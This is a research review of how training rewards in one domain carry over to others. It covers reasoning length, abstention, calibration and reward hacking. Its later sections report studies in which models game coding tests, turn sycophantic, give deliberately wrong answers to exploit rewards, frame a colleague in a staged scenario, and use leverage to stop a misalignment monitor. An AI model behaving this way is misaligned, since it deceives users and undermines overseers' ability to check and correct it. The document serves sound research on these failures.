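Bhaskar and colleagues compared models that learned to reason on math with models that learned to reason on chat prompts under a reward model. The math-trained models, some of which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing. They also scored below ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench. These results suggest that reasoning learned on math is of limited use in conversation, though the models had different training histories. The benchmark scores don't show whether the math-trained models reasoned only briefly on chat prompts or reasoned at length with little benefit.

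When Bhaskar and colleagues trained a Llama base model to reason before answering chat prompts, both its reasoning and its answers grew longer. The reward model received only the prompt and the final answer, so it could not reward long reasoning directly. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so training also reinforces long reasoning if it tends to lead to better-scoring answers. A judged reward can therefore encourage persistence in reasoning that is not shown to the judge. Alternatively, if the reward model scored long answers higher, the trained model could have learned to write more in general, including in its reasoning.

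Reinforcement learning also changed the content of the reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini compare a Llama model's reasoning on 1,024 WildBench prompts before and after training. Before, the model typically outlined the sections of an answer and worked through a checklist. Afterwards, it more often listed the constraints first, grouped ideas into themes, and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. This training used no math reward, so a judged reward alone can lead a chat model to revise its reasoning. Such revision is therefore not enough to show spillover from math.

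### Hidden reasoning on math and physics

Training on tasks with checkable answers can shorten hidden reasoning as well as lengthen it. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released models with the reasoning models they started from. All twenty were trained on competition math, and nearly all were trained on little or no physics. Yang tested them on both subjects.

Whether responses grew longer or shorter depended largely on the cap, the maximum length allowed in training. A response that hits the cap before reaching an answer gets no reward, so a low cap favors short responses. ProRL v2 learned to fit its solutions within its cap of 8,000 tokens. Polaris-1.7B had a much longer cap and wrote longer solutions, but it finished less often than its starting model, even within that cap.

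Yang split each accuracy gain into the part from finishing more answers within the length limit and the part from getting more of the finished answers right. In the four models that often hit the limit before training, finishing more answers added 7.8 percentage points on physics, and getting more finished answers right added only 0.2. The second figure rises to 2.1 when the comparison covers only problems that the model usually finishes both before and after training. A length habit learned on math therefore carried over to physics, although this result compares models before and after training, and both subjects have checkable answers.

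In a separate run, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on physics. After training, its solutions contained half as many words such as "wait" and "actually", and it was no less reliable on problems it had finished both before and after training. DeepSeek saw the opposite change in R1-Zero, which started from a model with no training in long reasoning. A verifiable reward can therefore increase persistence in a model that does little rechecking and reduce it in a model that does too much.

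Some of the removed text had been useful. Yang selected problems on which the trained models outscored the starting models within 4,000 tokens, then gave the starting models 64,000 tokens. The starting models' average score rose from 0.44 to 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the trained models. The starting models could solve many of these problems but needed more than 4,000 tokens to do so.

### Problems with no solution

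Unanswerable questions are a better test, because extra effort can't help. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from 582 grade-school math problems and gave both versions to various models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the average response length in tokens, including any reasoning, and how often the model pointed out that information was missing and either declined to answer or asked for it.

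| Model | Complete problem | Number missing | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

The two ordinary chat models wrote about as much whether or not a number was missing from the question, while the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when one was. The reasoning models often identified the gap early, then went back over the question and guessed at what the user had meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote sixteen times as much as GPT-4o but pointed out the gap about a third as often, so the extra length reflects a failure to stop rather than useful effort. GPT-o1 also wrote much more when a number was missing, but it pointed out the gap more often than either chat model did, so overlong answers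 don't always come with a failure to report the problem.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards, because the models also differ in many other ways. The last model in the table learned by imitating R1's responses, without reinforcement learning of its own. Fan and colleagues conclude that the habit can spread through imitation. A developer who trains a chat model on examples from a reasoning model could therefore pass on the habit without mixing rewards.

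In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models before and after training with verifiable rewards, using 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises. Asking for the missing information scored highest, followed by giving a formula with the unknown left in, then by declining to answer. Inventing a value without saying so scored lowest. Training on ordinary solvable problems cut the average score of Qwen3-8B from 22.8 to 8.7 and that of Qwen3-14B from 29.2 to 5.3. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 3.3 to 6.2, but it had little room to fall.

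After training, the Qwen models were more likely to give a definite answer, which is another way of failing to recognize that a problem has no solution. The scores depend only on how each response ended, so a model that invents a number after 200 tokens gets the same score as one that does so after 5,000. These results therefore can't confirm that training with verifiable rewards caused the long responses that Fan and colleagues found.

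Tong and colleagues then made about 30% of the training questions unsolvable and had a learned classifier score the responses to them, from 1 for asking for the missing information down to −1 for silently inventing a value. The run therefore mixed verifiable and judged rewards. Qwen3-8B's score on the missing-premise test rose to 51.7, while its MATH-500 score fell only from 93.4 to 92.6. The model could evidently learn when to stop without giving up on solvable problems.

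However, raising the share of unsolvable questions from 10% to 50% in shorter runs lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 92.5% to 82.1%. The drop may be spillover, with the model asking for more information on problems that already contain all it needs. It may also come from less practice on solvable problems. Sorting the wrong answers by type would show which, but Tong and colleagues report only accuracy for this comparison.

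On problems that do have solutions, it is harder to tell when persistence becomes wasteful. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) looks for early signs that a model cannot answer a question, both in the wording of its reasoning and in its internal state before it starts reasoning. It reports that acting on these signs saved 63% to 94% of tokens and largely preserved accuracy. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that on the AIME, extra tokens did not help when reasoning was failing to converge. Yang's results with 64,000 tokens suggest the opposite, so the value of continuing probably depends on whether the model is making slow progress or none.

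The same reasoning model can give up or persist on a hopeless task, depending on the setup. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models used more tokens as a puzzle got harder, then sharply fewer once it was too hard for them. But when two copies of a model took turns on the same puzzle, they kept generating tokens even if it had no solution.

Failure to stop may even result from too little reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes never finished reasoning, while larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. The report suggests, without testing this, that the small models had too little reinforcement learning on their own responses. This explanation would fit Yang's finding that a cap on length teaches a model to finish.

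### Length penalties

A length penalty gives the shorter of two correct responses a higher reward, so training reinforces brevity. Experiments that apply the penalty on one task and measure response length on another come close to directly testing whether this effect carries over.

*HAPO* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on math with a reward for short correct answers, then tested it on science questions (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). A control run set the weight of the length reward to zero, which should leave only the reward for correct answers.

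| Training on math | GPQA tokens | GPQA accuracy | LiveCodeBench tokens | LiveCodeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,296 | 34.3 | 15,070 | 16.4 |
| No length reward | 8,611 | 33.3 | 11,098 | 16.7 |
| With length reward | 7,563 | 32.3 | 9,933 | 16.8 |

Responses became 27% shorter on science and 34% shorter on code, but more than half of each reduction also occurred in the control run. Compared with that run, the length penalty on math shortened responses by 12% on science and 10% on code. The penalty's effect therefore carried over to both domains, but it was much smaller than a before-and-after comparison suggests.

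Two other studies found that ordinary training can shorten the responses of reasoning models. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), training on math without a length penalty already made solutions shorter, and adding the penalty shortened them further. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained on only eight competition problems and got shorter responses on multiple-choice science and engineering questions as well.

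Shorter responses can come from several changes in behavior. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) trained models to prefer short responses and found that most of the reduction in length came from wrong answers, which had been much longer than right ones. The models seem to have spent less time stuck. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), by contrast, most responses to grade-school problems no longer had a marked reasoning section after training with a penalty. That model had learned to skip the reasoning section on easy problems, and a user would notice no loss if the visible answer stayed the same.

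### One habit or several

Across the runs by Yin and colleagues, chat answers on AlpacaEval ranged from 400 to 729 tokens, while math solutions stayed within a much narrower range. If length were a single habit, training on one kind of task would lengthen or shorten responses on all of them, much as training on math or writing shifted entropy on every task Li and colleagues measured. In the toy model's terms, most of the change in visible length seems to have gone into parameters specific to the type of prompt.

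The length of hidden reasoning seems more like a shared behavior, at least among tasks with checkable answers, because training on math also changed it on physics, science questions and code. Stopping when a problem has no solution is probably another separate behavior. Tong and colleagues could train it with little effect on ordinary math, and GPT-o1 was good at pointing out a missing number but still wrote far too much about it.

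The largest gap in the evidence concerns hidden reasoning on judged tasks. None of these studies measures how long a model reasons about a chat prompt after training on math, or compares that length with a run that gave random rewards. The tests of length penalties use only tasks with checkable answers. Researchers could run a first test without new training by giving the wedding question and a few hundred others like it to *HAPO*'s two trained models, then counting the tokens before and after the marker that ends the reasoning. If the penalty on math had shortened only the reasoning, users would get answers of the same length with less deliberation behind them.

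## Tests of confidence and of willingness to abstain

A model can sound certain by stating a high probability, leaving out hedges such as "I think," or answering when it should have abstained. These habits can change separately, since a model might never decline a question and still give well-calibrated probabilities for its answers. Most of the results below measure habits rather than benchmark scores, but nearly always on questions that have a reference answer or are labeled unanswerable.

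### Why a 0-or-1 reward favors guessing

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else makes guessing pay more than abstaining, however small the chance p of being right. If a wrong answer costs λ instead and abstaining still earns 0, answering earns on average

**p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ**

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses λ points, an answer with probability p of being right has a positive expected score only when p exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ). The threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and 80% for λ = 4. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average when λ = 1 and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 when λ = 4.

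In GRPO, the effect depends on the other responses in the group. Take a group of eight responses in which two are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know." The advantages are:

| Response | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.21 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 | +0.77 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.99 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, abstentions and wrong answers both earn 0, so training discourages them equally. If none of the eight responses to a problem is right, they all earn the same reward and the group has no effect on training. Training therefore discourages abstention only on problems that the model sometimes solves. If a model also stops abstaining on unanswerable questions, that change must have carried over from answerable ones.

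In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that learning to predict the next word pushes models toward confident falsehoods before reinforcement learning begins, and that benchmarks that count only accuracy then reward guessing. A developer who picks the version with the best benchmark score could therefore favor a model that guesses, whatever reward it was trained on. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says such falsehoods aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

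### Abstention before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition math problems. They told the models to put "I don't know" in the answer box if they didn't know the answer. On word problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell in all four models, and also fell on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

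The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable math: ordinary / with 10% | Refusals, unanswerable facts: ordinary / with 10% | Accuracy, grade-school math: ordinary / with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 90% / 88% |
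| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 90% / 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 80% / 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 83% / 79% |

A reward given only on math problems therefore changed how often the models declined factual questions, by as much as 93 percentage points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. These tests make that hard to establish, because every answerable question in them was a math problem. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside math would get the same scores. The measure also doesn't count a response as a refusal if it explains what is missing but leaves the exact phrase out of the box.

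*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of questions. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, questions with false premises, and medical questions without the patient's details. A small Llama model decided whether each response abstained, counting caveats and requests for clarification as abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

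The benchmark's best-known result is that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating written-out reasoning. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models released after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference data, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on math and on instructions that a program can check. Abstention generally improved during the first two stages and got worse in the third, even though many of the test questions were unrelated to math. This looks like spillover from verifiable rewards, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and a control run with random rewards might have shown some of the same drop.

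The reasoning models seem to have lost the habit of abstaining more than the ability to recognize questions they shouldn't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models' reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. Abstention also rose when Kirichenko's team added a system prompt describing when to abstain. A prompt can't supply a missing skill, so the models must already have been able to recognize some of the questions that called for abstention.

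### Stating or training a penalty

Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized may not be enough to make it abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions on grade-school math, medicine and graduate-level science, let them abstain, and stated a penalty for wrong answers of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets one question in ten wrong earns about −9 points per question, while a model that always abstains earns 0.

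Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override what training has instilled, but the success of the system prompt on *AbstentionBench* suggests a narrower conclusion. That prompt described features of the question, such as a false premise, whereas a model can use a stated penalty only if it can estimate its own chance of error. Mohamadi and colleagues also didn't compare the models with versions from before their reinforcement learning, so their experiment can't show that verifiable rewards caused the failure.

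The researchers then put the penalty into the reward itself and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty, the model gave wrong answers about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, it gave wrong answers less than 2% of the time and abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and then fell back to 10%. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

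On harder math problems, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but also cut its right answers from 88.6% to about 63%. With λ = 1, the model got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the λ = 1 model averages 0.81 points per question, compared with 0.77 for λ = 0 and 0.60 for λ = 10. If a wrong answer loses ten points instead, the λ = 10 model does best, averaging about 0.35 points, compared with 0.25 for λ = 1 and −0.25 for λ = 0.

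Figures for later models suggest that reluctance to abstain varies widely between developers. The website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is probably the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. It can't be a share of all questions, because the site also lists GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%. These numbers are secondhand, newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the results can't be traced to any particular reward.

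### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to let the model answer but reward it for stating honest odds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward subtracts a squared error known as the Brier score:

**reward = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − (q − (1 if right, otherwise 0))²**

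If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. The first term grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. The reward still doesn't favor abstaining, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10%. The user therefore has to decide which answers are too uncertain to use.

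The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO. One set of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer from the text. Another set used 15,000 math problems. To compute the calibration error reported below, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

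| Training | Accuracy, same domain | Calibration error, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | Calibration error, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tested for HotpotQA runs) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (tested for math runs) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Math, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
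| Math, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Ordinary training with verifiable rewards improved calibration in the training domain and worsened it elsewhere. The model seems to have become fully certain of every answer, which would explain both results. When a model is almost always overconfident, its accuracy plus its calibration error roughly equals its average stated confidence. In the HotpotQA runs, that sum rose from about 93% before training to 100% afterwards, both on HotpotQA and on the other tests. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose enough to narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, but accuracy in the other domains hardly changed, so the gap widened there. After training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

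RLCR also changed confidence outside the training domain. This comparison is closer to a controlled one because both runs used the same questions. The RLCR prompt asked for an analysis of uncertainty before the confidence figure, which could have helped by itself. But when Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model for the same analysis, its error in other domains fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model's error was 0.26 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

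### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In those runs, RLCR lowered accuracy in the training domain by less than a point. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration conflict more deeply. If a model is overconfident overall but more confident when it is right, making its right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, while better calibration would require lowering it. They prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration then point in partly opposite directions. However, the proof holds the target accuracy fixed, and an update that improves accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

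Their own GRPO run on Qwen3-8B shows both effects. As the model trained on math, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. But the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 across five math benchmarks, because accuracy rose by 11 points.

Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by giving the reasoning and the stated confidence separate advantages, so that correctness affects only the solution tokens and calibration affects only the confidence tokens. The target for the stated confidence is based partly on the share of correct answers in the whole group, which is less noisy than the correctness of a single answer. This method reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

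Plain GRPO scored 60.4%, about four points higher than RLCR. Most of that difference may come from the answer format, because the GRPO model scored only 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. RLCR trailed by more on some hard tests. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 32.8% and GRPO scored 40.0%, with both models stating their confidence.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some plausible rewards encourage a model to be wrong on purpose. If the reward doubles the Brier term, an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. The model then does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

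They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with this reward on a similar version of HotpotQA. Accuracy on hard questions was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% after training on correctness alone. On one math dataset accuracy fell to zero, but on another it hardly changed, even on problems the model usually got wrong. An incentive to be wrong evidently doesn't always lower accuracy. One possible reason is that training can reinforce a response only if the model sometimes produces it.

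Some of the models that exploited these rewards answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues count this as reward hacking because it lowers accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues deliberately train much the same behavior, and with λ = 1 the threshold is the same 50%. Whether the behavior is desirable depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

In a later paper, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three possible diagnoses for a patient with a probability for each, for example tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward counts the correct diagnoses and subtracts the average Brier score. The lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in sets of three separate answers from a model trained with single-answer RLCR. However, the first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time,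 compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Training a model to give one answer seems to improve that answer, even though the model leaves out the alternatives.

### Reward models prefer confident wording

Judged rewards can also favor confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on general-knowledge, commonsense and math questions. They compared plain answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is." A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one, but all five scored the plain one higher. The models' accuracy at picking the right answer also fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged.

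The researchers largely removed this preference without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, took the difference between the averages, and removed that direction from the activations. The corrected reward models scored plain wording higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording higher on those they had ranked wrongly. The activations apparently contained some information about the models' reliability, which the preference for directness had masked. The study tested trained reward models on short answers, so it doesn't show how a language model acting as judge would score a hedged essay.

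A biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident chatbot, though. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on chat prompts with GRPO, using one of the same five reward models. After 600 updates, the model's stated confidence was no higher than before. When they added a penalty for long responses, the responses got shorter, but stated confidence rose and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. The result held over four runs at each setting.

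Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that when length no longer raises the reward, training exploits other features that the reward model scores highly, including confidence. In a mixed run, a developer might add a length penalty to control long reasoning and find that chat answers have become more assertive. Without a comparison run, the developer could easily attribute the change to the math reward instead.

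### Tracing the source of a confident answer

The correctness reward and the judged reward can both push a model toward certainty, so a confident chat answer isn't enough to tell which one caused it. The most direct test is to count unhedged claims in new chat answers from the judged-only run, the mixed run and the control run with random math rewards, with any length penalty the same in all three. A higher count in the mixed run than in the control would point to the correctness reward. If the counts are equal across the three runs but lower in the starting model, the chat training is the more likely source.

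A second experiment could test whether the two sources reinforce each other. It would need four mixed runs, one for each combination of math reward (correctness or RLCR) and chat reward model (original or corrected). If replacing the correctness reward makes chat answers more cautious only when the reward model is also corrected, the original reward model was enough to keep the tone confident by itself. However, RLCR might add caution that the model didn't have before training, so the run with random math rewards is still the right baseline for judging whether the correctness reward made the model less cautious.

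No existing study comes close to this. The other domains in the RLCR experiments were trivia, science, commonsense and math, which all have reference answers, and the prompt required the model to give its confidence as a number. *AbstentionBench* includes subjective and moral questions, but it records only whether a model abstained. A model could state careful percentages on trivia questions and still give overconfident advice about a wedding. The advice as a whole has no single probability of being right, but it usually contains claims that do, such as how much a bridesmaid typically spends. Researchers could check each of those claims and measure how often the model states false ones without hedging.

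## Experiments that reward cheating in one domain and test another

Cheating is easier to trace from one task to another than a confident tone is, because researchers can add a flaw to one task's reward and leave every other task unchanged. Nobody did this for the style habits that spread in deployed models. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting such a flaw without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might tamper with the tests in a coding task, or agree with a user's mistakes in chat because the reward model scores agreement highly. The experiments below mostly measure how often models cheat, deceive or do harm, so nearly all of them are evidence about habits rather than benchmark scores.

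### From code to chat and back

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested both directions. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, on three tasks, each with its own way to cheat. In chat, the model could cheat through sycophancy, which they measured by whether it kept a correct answer when the user disagreed. In summarization, it could pad its summaries. In coding, it could exploit the visible tests instead of solving the problem, and GPT-4 judged which it had done. The table gives the rate of each kind of cheating, in percent.

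| Kind of cheating measured | Trained on none of the tasks | Trained on sycophancy | Trained on length bias | Trained on code gaming | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2 | 72.4 | 41.8 | 58.7 | 68.9 |
| Length bias | 8.1 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 31.4 | 78.1 |
| Code gaming | 4.2 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 61.3 | 59.7 |

Training on code gaming raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, although it included no chat data, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming by 24.1 points. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the effects compound when a model has experience with several kinds of cheating, but the last column supports this only for length. Each of the other two rates is slightly lower than after training on that task alone.

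The model in these runs was built to look for exploits. A second network, the auditor, estimated whether each response was genuine or an exploit, and the model earned more for getting past it:

**reward = reward model's score + λ × log(auditor's probability that the response is genuine)**

An ordinary run has no such term, so cheating might spread less there. However, the in-domain rates for sycophancy and code gaming, 72.4% and 61.3%, are identical to those Beigi and colleagues report for plain PPO without an auditor. If both sets of figures are right, the extra term did not make the model cheat more on the task it was trained on.

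A bigger problem for the present question is that the formula includes a reward model's score but no test result. The paper doesn't make clear whether passing the tests earned any reward on code, so the behavior may have spread between two kinds of task that both had judged rewards. There was also no run on the same coding problems with the exploits closed. The 22.5 points would therefore include any increase in sycophancy that came from training Llama-2-7B against a reward model on code, rather than from gaming the tests. A larger or newer model might also behave differently.

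The study suggests that the link between code gaming and sycophancy probably lies in the trained model, not the reward model. Inside the reward model, sycophantic and padded responses produced nearly the same pattern of activity, while code gaming formed a separate cluster. An auditor trained on padding was therefore better at detecting sycophancy than one trained on code gaming (0.75 against 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If the habits had spread because they exploit the same weakness in the reward model, training on padding should have raised sycophancy more than training on code gaming did, but padding raised it by only 5.6 points. One possible explanation for the link comes from an earlier post, *reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, which points out that reasoning about how a response will be evaluated is useful for cheating in many environments, so reinforcing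 it in one could strengthen it in the rest.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

In 2025, Anthropic reported that language models that learned to reward hack in its production coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful or deceptive behavior that follows from narrow training. Outsiders could not check the result because neither the environments nor the model was public. In March 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute published a replication using open models, with two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

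The team trained the models on programming-contest problems with three known flaws in the scoring. In one setting, the prompt described the exploits and included an instruction not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the exploits, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles and posts that mentioned them. The reward came from the tests, with a smaller amount for correct formatting, so neither setting included a judged reward.

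The control run used the same training with the exploits disabled, rather than the random rewards described in the first section. Comparing this run with the one that allowed exploits separates the effects of learning to cheat from those of learning to code. The comparison can't show how a verifiable reward without exploits affects a model's behavior, because both runs use a verifier.

The team then ran six tests of misalignment, with a judge that counted only clear malice as misaligned, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. Two of the tests are staged scenarios. In Frame Colleague, the model works as a trading assistant and can fabricate a violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. In Monitor Disruption, it can use compromising information to stop the rollout of a system that detects misalignment. The table shows the percentage of misaligned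 responses in some of the runs where the model learned to cheat.

| Model and setting | Open-ended questions | Questions about its goals and alignment | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
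| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Judging by the averages, the two tests left out of the table contributed almost nothing. In the most misaligned run, Frame Colleague alone accounts for 84% of the total. The team also chose the rows for the prompt setting for their egregious behavior, so they show the worst cases.

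The evidence for spillover is weaker still when the results are compared with the control runs. In the document setting, misalignment clearly rose in Olmo 32B, but the rise in Olmo 7B is doubtful because its control run also became more misaligned. The larger GPT-OSS model hardly changed in the prompt setting, and neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat in the document setting. When the team accidentally combined the documents and the prompt, misalignment rose in three models and fell in the larger GPT-OSS. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so the final rates in the document setting can't be attributed entirely to the reward.

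### A stronger replication and a null result

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a much more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, described the exploits in the prompt, and trained with GRPO for 24 updates. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never discovered cheating. It also stayed low in a control environment where the flaws were patched. With five runs per condition, this is better evidence than the AI Security Institute's replication, though it covers a single model.

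The two studies also measured different things. Eight of the ten components in Jose and Stastny's score are ratings of long simulated conversations, on scales that include "disappointing" behavior and cooperation with a user's harmful request. A judge that counts only clear malice would miss much of this behavior. The scores of Jose and Stastny's cheating models, between 0.25 and 0.36, therefore can't be compared with the other study's averages of 4% and 13%.

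Yudelson and Ivanov found the opposite in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, without giving the models documents or hints about the exploits. Both models learned to cheat on these tasks and also cheated more on unfamiliar ones, including a chess environment. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating.

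Yet misalignment stayed at around 1% or below on general questions and near zero on Anthropic's six tests. The one exception was Kimi on Monitor Disruption, which the untrained model also sometimes failed. An automated audit found no significant difference between GPT-OSS before and after training. Apart from a slight length penalty, all reinforcement came from the coding environments.

Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to maximize reward. In new environments, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, even when a little exploration would have turned up a better one. The models also cheated far more on software tasks than on other tasks. In terms of the toy model of elaboration, training mostly changed the parameters that respond to software tasks and changed the shared ones only a little.

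Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. The choice of models can't fully explain it, because both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code. The variety of exploits might matter, since a model with only three exploits to learn may learn cheating as a single trait. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that this explanation is partly after the fact.

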